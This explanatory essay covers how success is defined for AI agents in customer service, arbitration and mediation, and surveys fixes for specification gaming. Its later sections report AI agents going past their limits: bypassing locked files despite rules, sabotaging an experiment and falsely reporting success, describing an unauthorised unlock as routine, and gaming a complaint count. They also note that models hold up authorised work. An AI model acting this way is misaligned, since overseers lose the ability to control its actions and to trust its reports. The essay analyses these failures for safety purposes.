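In the mediation trials, researchers could read every conversation and score it in several ways. A company that sells an AI service needs a definition of success that a program can apply to each case, and it may base its fees on that definition.

Fin is a customer-service agent that the software company Intercom launched in 2023. Businesses use it to answer their customers' questions and complaints, and pay Intercom $0.99 for each conversation it resolves. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher), Intercom's help article on billing, defines two kinds of resolution, both charged at the same price. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help.

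A conversation therefore counts as resolved when the customer leaves without replying, even if the answer was useless. Sher confirms that a business still pays when a frustrated customer leaves. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to staff, the business doesn't pay.

The definition excludes some silent customers. Replying to a greeting doesn't count as an answer, and if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply, Intercom records no resolution. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. As written, though, that rule doesn't cover a customer who telephones instead or asks their bank to reverse the payment.

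Sher also writes that a business never pays for a conversation in which the customer explicitly asks for a person, but then gives an exception. If a business has set Fin to collect information from customers who ask for a person, and the customer stops replying at that stage, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Intercom doesn't charge for a phone call if the caller asks for a person or gives up during the transfer.

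Stripe handles Intercom's billing. Its case study *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that a business pays only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Another Stripe case study correctly says that the business also pays when the customer doesn't ask for more help.

### One hundred customers

Suppose 100 customers contact a business that uses an agent like Fin. Forty confirm that it solved their problem, 30 leave without saying whether it did, and 30 go to staff. The resolution rate is 70 per cent if the silent customers count as resolved and 40 per cent if they don't.

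The business then hides the link to its staff behind several menus, and 20 of the 30 customers who would have used it give up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who confirm a solution | 40 | 40 |
| Customers who leave silently | 30 | 50 |
| Customers who reach staff | 30 | 10 |
| Resolution rate, counting silence | 70% | 90% |
| Resolution rate, counting only confirmations | 40% | 40% |
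| Charge at $0.99, counting silence | $69.30 | $89.10 |

The agent solves no more problems than before. If staff solve nine in ten of the cases that reach them, they solved 27 before the change and solve 9 after it. The resolution rate rises by 20 points even though 18 fewer customers get help.

The lower rate isn't accurate either, because many people who get a good answer close the window without saying so. If one takes the confirmations at face value, the agent might have solved from 40 to 70 problems before the change. The business could narrow this range by asking a random sample of the silent customers a few days later whether their problem was solved. If a third of them said yes, the estimate would be 50. Counting only confirmations would also give an agent an incentive to pester people for a "thanks" that they gave out of politeness.

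A business that buys Fin has some reason to check the count, because it pays for every customer who goes silent, and Intercom lets it look up each conversation it paid for. But $0.99 may well be less than a staff reply costs, so in the short run the business can save money when a customer gives up. In a refund dispute, the business is also the other party. The customer knows best whether the problem is solved but has no say in how "resolved" is defined.

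What Intercom earns when Fin passes a customer to staff depends on the reason for the handoff. It still charges $0.99 if Fin is following a procedure that the business set up to end in a handoff, but it normally charges nothing if the customer asked for a person. Intercom can also earn more when Fin guesses what a vague message means than when it asks. If the customer leaves after Fin answers, Intercom charges for a resolution, but it charges nothing if the customer leaves after Fin asks what they meant.

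These are incentives for Intercom, and they don't show that Fin has learned to guess or to keep people away from staff. It could learn either behavior if developers trained it on the number of resolutions, or if they kept whichever of several versions had the highest resolution rate.

A researcher could look for this by comparing successive versions of an agent. It would be a bad sign if silent exits rose while confirmations stayed level and more customers complained through other channels. Sher's article explains how Intercom counts resolutions but doesn't give the numbers of confirmed and assumed ones. An outsider would need those numbers and would also need to know what the silent customers did next.

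### An AI draft and a human signature

Unlike a mediator, an arbitrator decides the dispute, and courts can enforce the decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards. Both parties must agree to use it.

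Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the party bringing the claim pays $2,500, and the two sides exchange written arguments and evidence. The AI summarises these, and the parties can comment on the summaries. It then drafts an award, which may include damages, with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

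The rules call the AI's contribution a "preliminary decision". *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's public description of the service, says that the tool doesn't decide cases and that a human always does. Both descriptions are accurate if the arbitrator thinks each case through afresh, but if arbitrators mostly sign the AI's draft, the AI is deciding in practice. The parties can't tell which is happening, because they never see the draft. The AI also selects the arbitrator who will review its work, although a party can object on grounds such as bias and get a replacement.

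Publishing how often arbitrators change the drafts would help, but it wouldn't show why they leave others unchanged. If they approved 95 out of 100 without changes, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might be deferring to them. The AAA could find out which by giving the same documents to other arbitrators without the draft, or by planting errors in test cases and seeing how many the reviewers catch.

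The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises results on speed and cost, reporting that cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost 35 to 45 per cent less. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found that the service had still not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The original figures therefore can't have come from disputes the launched service had decided.

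The figures for speed are also hard to reconcile. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the AAA estimated that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. If the low and high ends of the two ranges match up, cases would take 40 to 50 per cent less time, about twice the advertised reduction. The deadlines in the rules add up to 45 business days, or about nine weeks, not counting the time for comments on the summaries. A case could finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties filed early or the AAA started counting later.

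None of these figures measures whether the decisions are right. An award ends a case whether or not the loser thinks it fair, so a count of awards can't measure agreement. A case can also end without an award. The AAA closes a case and keeps the fee if the claimant never submits the supporting argument and evidence and the other side has no counterclaim. The claimant may have settled privately or given up. The term in the rules for such a case is "closed", not "resolved", and a fair report of results would count it separately from cases with an award.

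The human review matters more because courts rarely correct an arbitrator's mistakes. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts generally can't examine arbitrators' reasoning. He doubted that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award.

Some courts and legislators are more concerned about who made the decision. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) describes a law that, from January 2027, forbids arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. It also reports that a Quebec court annulled an award because the arbitrator had delegated decision-making this way. Lawyers could argue either way on whether an arbitrator who reviews an AI's draft has delegated part of the decision. The answer might depend on how carefully the arbitrator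 reviewed the draft, which the parties can't see.

### What mediators count as success

For *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026), Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates. The mediators had an average of 13.6 years of experience and handled workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes.

Many of the mediators judged success by how the parties communicated rather than by whether they signed anything. Ana, a divorce mediator, looked for a civil conversation. Mike described colleagues who get things off their chests, agree to disagree and go back to work with nothing in writing. A count of written settlements would record this as a failure. A mediator can also mistake a failure for a success. Ivy thought a half-hour session with a couple had gone well until the husband wrote to her that his wife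 was verbally abusive and that they couldn't continue together.

A court that sends cases to mediators to shorten its waiting list has a reason to count settlements. A mediator whose work depended on that count would have a reason to pressure reluctant people to settle. Sophie, another divorce mediator, thinks pushing for agreement oversteps her role. Garcia Ayala and colleagues found business and small-claims mediators more directive, and attribute this to those mediators' links with courts. That is weak evidence of pressure to settle, because the study doesn't compare mediators whose employers count settlements with those whose employers don't.

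Mediators could also raise their settlement rate by choosing their cases. All 21 assess whether a dispute is suitable before they begin, although those who work for institutions have limited discretion. Suppose a mediator settles 90 per cent of 60 easy cases and 40 per cent of 40 hard ones, for an overall rate of 70 per cent. Turning away the hard cases would raise the rate to 90 per cent but leave 16 more disputes unsettled.

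But pressure and haste aren't always bad for the parties. Stephen persuaded a husband who wanted his wife put out on the street to accept a fairer agreement. Some of Ana's clients knowingly gave up money they might have won in court because they wanted to leave a violent marriage quickly. An outsider who saw only the terms of such a settlement might think the mediator had failed the client.

### Whose interests an agent would serve

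Most of the mediators wanted help from AI. Sixteen were interested in an AI co-mediator that would support a session without taking it over, 10 wanted live notes and suggested questions, and 8 wanted help drafting agreements, which Ivy said could take as long as seven hours. Sophie also wanted an AI to tell people how likely they were to succeed in another process, since she felt a mediator couldn't. Lina was warier, and described a case in which an AI suggested a settlement figure, the parties fixated on it, and the negotiation stalled.

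The interviews also showed that the people and institutions involved in a dispute can have different interests. Noah had dealt with lawyers who postured when their clients might have settled, and Garcia Ayala and colleagues note that lawyers paid by the hour can gain from delay. Institutions may assign cases that a mediator would rather decline. An agent might have to choose among the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the institution and whoever pays for it, and the researchers argue that any choice will go against at least one of them.

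They designed three imaginary agents to explore this. One would screen cases for signs of partner violence and tell the mediator to stop if the risk seemed too high. That could protect some people but would also block the quick exit that Ana's clients wanted. Another agent would display possible terms on a screen during the talks. This agent might present a quick cash payment as the best result for everyone when the payment mainly suited one side's lawyer.

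The researchers also warn that agents "priced per agreement" might favour whoever is in the best position to decide quickly. They didn't build or test any of the agents, so this is a prediction. Charging per resolution is already normal in customer service, as Fin's price shows, and the same pricing could distort mediation. For example, when a landlord's lawyer is ready to sign today but the tenant wants a week to get advice, the company selling the agent gets paid sooner if the tenant doesn't wait.

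## Ways of stating the goal better

If a mediation company charged by the month instead of by the agreement, its agent might stop hurrying the tenant, but the agent would still need a goal that rules out bad ways of getting a signature. Researchers have proposed several fixes, and the office agent, which scored best by closing the complaints form, is a useful example for testing them.

### Listing forbidden means

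The manager's bans failed because the agent responded to each one by finding another shortcut. Current models usually obey bans, though. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions short and continued each one with a language model playing the user and the computer. In one scenario, the coding agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to bypass the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, perhaps because they took it for a fault. When the project's instructions forbade editing or unlocking read-only files, Terra and DeepSeek stopped trying to bypass the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 runs. In one, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and concluded that it needed to work around it.

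In another run, Kimi K3 unlocked the file, reread the rule, left the file alone and put the change in a different file. This complied with the ban if the lock was meant to protect the file's text, but not if it was meant to keep the program's behaviour fixed. A ban on closing the complaints form has the same gap, because an agent can leave the form open and make it useless.

Stating what the agent may do also helps. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless jobs such as tidying a folder and recorded whether they went further, for example by deleting the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 per cent of scenarios when the request left out what the user had consented to, and in none of the otherwise identical scenarios when the request included it. Qu and colleagues regard such a statement as a flaw in a test, because the agent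 can match its actions against the text instead of working out the boundary for itself, but the same property makes it useful in an instruction.

### Penalising side effects

A manager who can't list every bad action might instead penalise the damage they do. Suppose the agent minimises

score = complaints + λ × side effects,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The side-effect figures here are invented, like the complaint figures.

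| Action | Complaints | Side effects | Wins when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the form | 0 | 8 | below 0.5 |
| Transfer one party | 1 | 6 | 0.5 to 0.67 |
| False reports of concessions | 2 | 7 | never |
| Keep the parties apart | 3 | 3 | 0.67 to 2.9 |
| Mediate | 8.8 | 1 | 2.9 to 11.2 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | above 11.2 |

Each boundary is the value of λ at which two scores are equal. Separation scores 3 + 3λ and mediation 8.8 + λ, so they tie at λ = 2.9. Below that value the agent takes a shortcut, and above λ = 11.2 it does nothing about the quarrel. The manager can't use the complaints data to choose λ. Choosing λ = 5 means deciding that one unit of side effects is as bad as five complaints a month.

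How the program measures side effects matters more than the weight it gives them. False reports never win here because a transfer leads to fewer complaints and has smaller side effects. But a lie leaves no trace in a personnel system, so a program that looked for changed records might score its side effects as 0. Lying would then win at every λ above 0.25, and no weight would make the agent mediate. Mediation can win at some weight only if the program scores the lie's side effects above about 1.6.

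Researchers have tried to define side effects without listing them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses the idea that damage makes some states of the world harder to get back to. The reachability of a state s from the current state s̃ is

R(s̃; s) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from s̃ to s, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the agent's policies. If γ is 0.9, a state exactly five steps away has a reachability of 0.59 and a state that nobody can reach has 0. The agent pays a penalty for making states less reachable than they would otherwise have been.

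This works well for a broken vase, but less well for a quarrel. Closing a complaints form barely reduces reachability because someone can reopen it with one click, regardless of what happens to staff while it is closed. An apology that ends a feud can't be taken back, so the penalty might count it as damage. Mediation is supposed to produce lasting changes in people, and a general measure of change doesn't distinguish the changes they would welcome from those they wouldn't.

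### Limiting optimisation

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard the agent searches for a low score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from the actions a trusted person would take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the best fraction q.

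Suppose a personnel officer handled 1,000 past disputes by mediating 600 times, keeping the parties apart 200 times, doing nothing 150 times, transferring someone 45 times, giving false reports 4 times and closing the form once. With q = 0.5, the agent picks at random from the 500 cases with the lowest expected complaints: the one form closure, the 45 transfers, the 4 false reports, the 200 separations and 250 of the mediations. It mediates half the time and closes the form one time in 500, whereas an agent that minimised complaints would close it every time. The agent's expected complaints are 5.7 a month, compared with 8.9 for the officer.

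No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the officer. So if the officer's choices cause an average harm of k that the complaint count leaves out, the agent's average harm is at most k/q. With the side-effect figures from the table, the officer averages about 1.5, so the limit is 3.0, and the agent averages 2.3. This limit holds even if nobody measures the harm. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, an apple picked at random from a large heap with one rotten apple is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected any of the apples.

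The agent still depends on a well-chosen q. At q = 0.1 it never mediates, because separations, transfers and the five worst cases fill the top 100 places. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when such an agent could adjust its own threshold.

Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee also needs a limit on how much better an action can be than the proxy suggests. Suppose some of the officer's mediations restored old friendships, a benefit the complaint count doesn't measure. Those successes could make the officer's average look fine even if the transfers did terrible harm. An agent with a small q would then copy the transfers and drop the mediations that had offset their harm.

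Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. Systems trained to maximise the proxy gamed it in all three, and the quantilizers did better on the true score. But imitating the demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the tasks. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the third, which involved a hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01.

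The method must also start from a trusted person's record, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such a record would come from. A personnel department might have one for office disputes, but nobody has one for AI agents in conflict over a shared program. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is pessimistic about making agents optimise less strongly in general, because this restricts useful planning as well as harmful planning.

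### Treating the goal as uncertain

An agent that isn't sure what its goal is has a reason to find out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this idea mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In what is now often called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, both their actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does. Because they share the reward, both gain when the human teaches the robot about θ.

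Suppose the office agent estimates a 70 per cent chance that the manager wants staff to be heard and a 30 per cent chance that he only wants a clean file. Closing the form is worth −40 in the first case and 10 in the second, so its expected value is −25. Mediating is worth 6 and 2, so its expected value is 4.8. If the agent can ask the manager which he wants, it can mediate in the first case and close the form in the second. Asking lowers the value by 1, so the expected value is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 6.2. This is the highest of the three, so the agent asks.

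Suppose the form breaks before the agent asks, and the manager quickly fixes it. If he would do this with probability 0.95 when he wants staff to be heard and 0.1 when he doesn't, the probability that he wants them to be heard rises from 70 per cent to about 96 per cent. Mediating is now worth 5.8 and asking 5.2, so the agent mediates without asking. An agent built to minimise complaints would have treated the repaired form as an obstacle.

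The inference is only as good as the agent's understanding of the manager. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a recent version of the model, makes explicit that what the robot learns from an action depends on how the human chooses actions in general. If this manager fixes every broken form out of habit, the agent can learn nothing from seeing this one fixed, and an agent unaware of the habit would become confident for no good reason.

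Correctly inferring the manager's goal doesn't protect the two employees if the manager only wants a clean file. Taking their wishes into account raises the question of whose goal counts. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people who want different things. The paper points out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such a robot, and that people may mislead it about their preferences. For example, if one employee would gain 4 from moving a shared desk and the other would gain 6 from leaving it, an agent that maximises their total gain leaves the desk where it is, unless the first employee convinces it that she would gain 10.

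Fickinger and colleagues examine whether people pretend less when they have to live with the results. In their game, people reveal their preferences by choosing among options, and they get what they choose. Suppose the first employee could convince the agent only by working in the corridor for a week. If she would hate that by more than 4, she would do better to be honest. In mediation, exaggerating usually takes only a few words. Adding up gains is also a judgment about fairness, since it lets one person's large gain outweigh another's loss, and a mediator has no authority to impose that judgment.

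### Written specifications

Developers of language models also write down how a model should generally behave, so that each user doesn't have to. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes a "chain of command" for deciding whose instructions apply when they conflict, and expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

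This gives an office agent a reason not to close the form even if the manager never mentions it. It helps less with the dispute itself, because two employees who use the same mediator may both be users with equal standing and opposite requests. In that case, a ranking of instructions doesn't settle which request to follow.

A specification also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put each model in a fictional AI laboratory where it had already objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one case, it replaced the data with zeros and reported that the experiment had run normally and succeeded. Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published no comparable specification for Gemini, and they judge the sabotage against lines from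 Claude's constitution.

But models whose developers do publish specifications often intervened too. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 7, though both told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, particularly in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so these counts can't be used to rank the models. Telling the parties about an intervention is much better than hiding it, but the mediator has still overruled them.

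### Do models stop and ask?

Several tests from 2026 measured whether agents stay within what a user has authorised and whether they consult the user first. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) based 286 tasks on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Four models carried out each task under various settings and overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall.

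Agents consulted the user before finishing in only about a third of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs, compared with 21.6 per cent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software and the type of task. However, the agents chose when to consult the user, so doing so may not have caused all of the difference.

Models also seem to consult users less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether to act, seek permission, request a missing fact or refuse, then had them do the same tasks with simulated tools. All ten asked the user less often when acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent of cases. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including that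 only the first mentioned permission.

Pochampally also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. Models became far less willing to act when the user hadn't asked for the action, but whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. Giving so little weight to whether others will see something would be a serious weakness in a mediator, whose main risk is often passing a message to the wrong person.

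When a written rule settled what to do, the three models that Pochampally tested were right at least 97.3 per cent of the time, and all six of their mistakes in applying plainly worded rules were unnecessary questions. Asking too often is also a problem, because a mediator that sought approval for every sentence would be useless. Pochampally reports that *SteerBench-Work* (2026) found that models judging a proposed action were far more likely to hold up authorised work than to allow unsafe work. The instruction in that test is to involve a person only when an action is materially risky, such as when it is destructive, sensitive or hard to reverse.

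The software around the model can matter more than the model. Qu and colleagues tested agents in OpenHands, which they describe as asking before it continues, and in three more permissive products. Agents overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs in OpenHands and in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent in the other products. However, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between OpenHands and two other frameworks, so the benefit may depend on how people configure the product or on the tasks they give it.

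### Judging the steps as well as the result

Scoring only the final outcome misses most overstepping. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent overstepped in 19.1 per cent of the runs that completed the task, almost the same as the rate for all runs. A check only for task completion would have passed those runs despite the overstepping.

Developers can train a system on an overseer's approval or disapproval of each step and ignore whatever happens beyond a short horizon, a method described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Suppose the office agent adds a signature requirement to the complaints form, and complaints fall a month later. Ordinary training would reward the agent for the fall and so reinforce the requirement. Under the approval method, the agent earns a reward for the requirement only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea at the time. The paper cites experiments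 in which this method prevented reward hacking that takes several steps.

The overseer has to see what the agent did, not just how the agent described it. In one of Lim and Neo's runs, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that a file was deliberately locked, removed the lock, and described each step in its messages as a routine repair. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

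Mediation makes this harder because the actions are mostly words. "He is ready to apologise" reads like skilful mediation whether or not it is true. An overseer could catch false reports by checking some of the mediator's statements with the person they are about, if both parties agreed to this beforehand.

### Good solutions that nobody foresaw

All these repairs can also exclude good solutions. Suppose the two employees quarrel because their duties overlap, and dividing the duties differently would leave 2 complaints a month. Reorganising the work is a big change, so the program scores its side effects as 4. At λ = 5, this solution scores 22 and mediation 13.8, so the agent rejects an arrangement that both employees might have liked. A quantilizer would never find it unless the personnel officer had sometimes done the same. An overseer who approved only familiar steps would reject it too.

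Most of this loss is avoidable in a dispute, because a mediator can suggest a solution without carrying it out. In Mary Parker Follett's example, a reader could propose opening the window in the next room before anyone opened it. The constraints can therefore limit what the agent does while leaving it free to suggest nearly anything. If the employees and the manager accept the new division of duties, a penalty on side effects should no longer discourage the change.

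Suggestions can do harm, since the facilitators in the charity trials shifted money just by repeating people's proposals. Waiting for consent also takes time, which matters if someone is in danger. A rule that requires consent is meant to exclude solutions that work only if one party doesn't know about them, such as a false report of a concession.

### A rewritten instruction

The manager's original instruction was to minimise complaints. A better one for the same agent might read:

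> Help the two employees agree on how to work together. Begin only if both consent. Either may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and nobody may penalise them for it. You may talk to them together or separately and suggest any arrangement, however unusual. Pass on what one tells you only with that person's permission, and tell both at the start that you will keep confidences. Say nothing false or misleading. Do not change the complaints system, anyone's duties or any record. Stop and contact the named personnel officer if either employee asks you to, if anyone reports threats or harassment, or if three meetings bring no progress. If you are unsure whether you may do something, ask the officer first. The employees decide whether to accept an arrangement. If it needs the company's authority or affects other staff, the manager decides after consulting everyone affected. A clear statement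 of what they still disagree about is an acceptable result. Call the dispute resolved only if each employee confirms this privately to the officer, and again a month later.

The second paragraph rules out all four of the agent's shortcuts, as well as the supervisor's signature, which the manager never thought to ban. It lists what the agent may do, so the manager doesn't have to predict what else it might try. The complaint count is no longer a target, but the officer can still watch it for signs of trouble. The conditions for stopping are specific for a similar reason. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) contrasts a prompt that merely lets an agent quit with one that specifies when it should, such as when it can't rule out harm from any available action.

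Nobody has tested this instruction. Its weakest point is consent, because an employee who fears for her job may agree to anything, and a private conversation with the personnel officer helps only if she trusts the officer. The manager also shouldn't rely on the wording alone, because Kimi K3 broke a plain written rule in 13 of 100 runs. An agent doesn't need access to the personnel system to mediate, and without that access it couldn't close the form or transfer anyone, however it interpreted its instructions.
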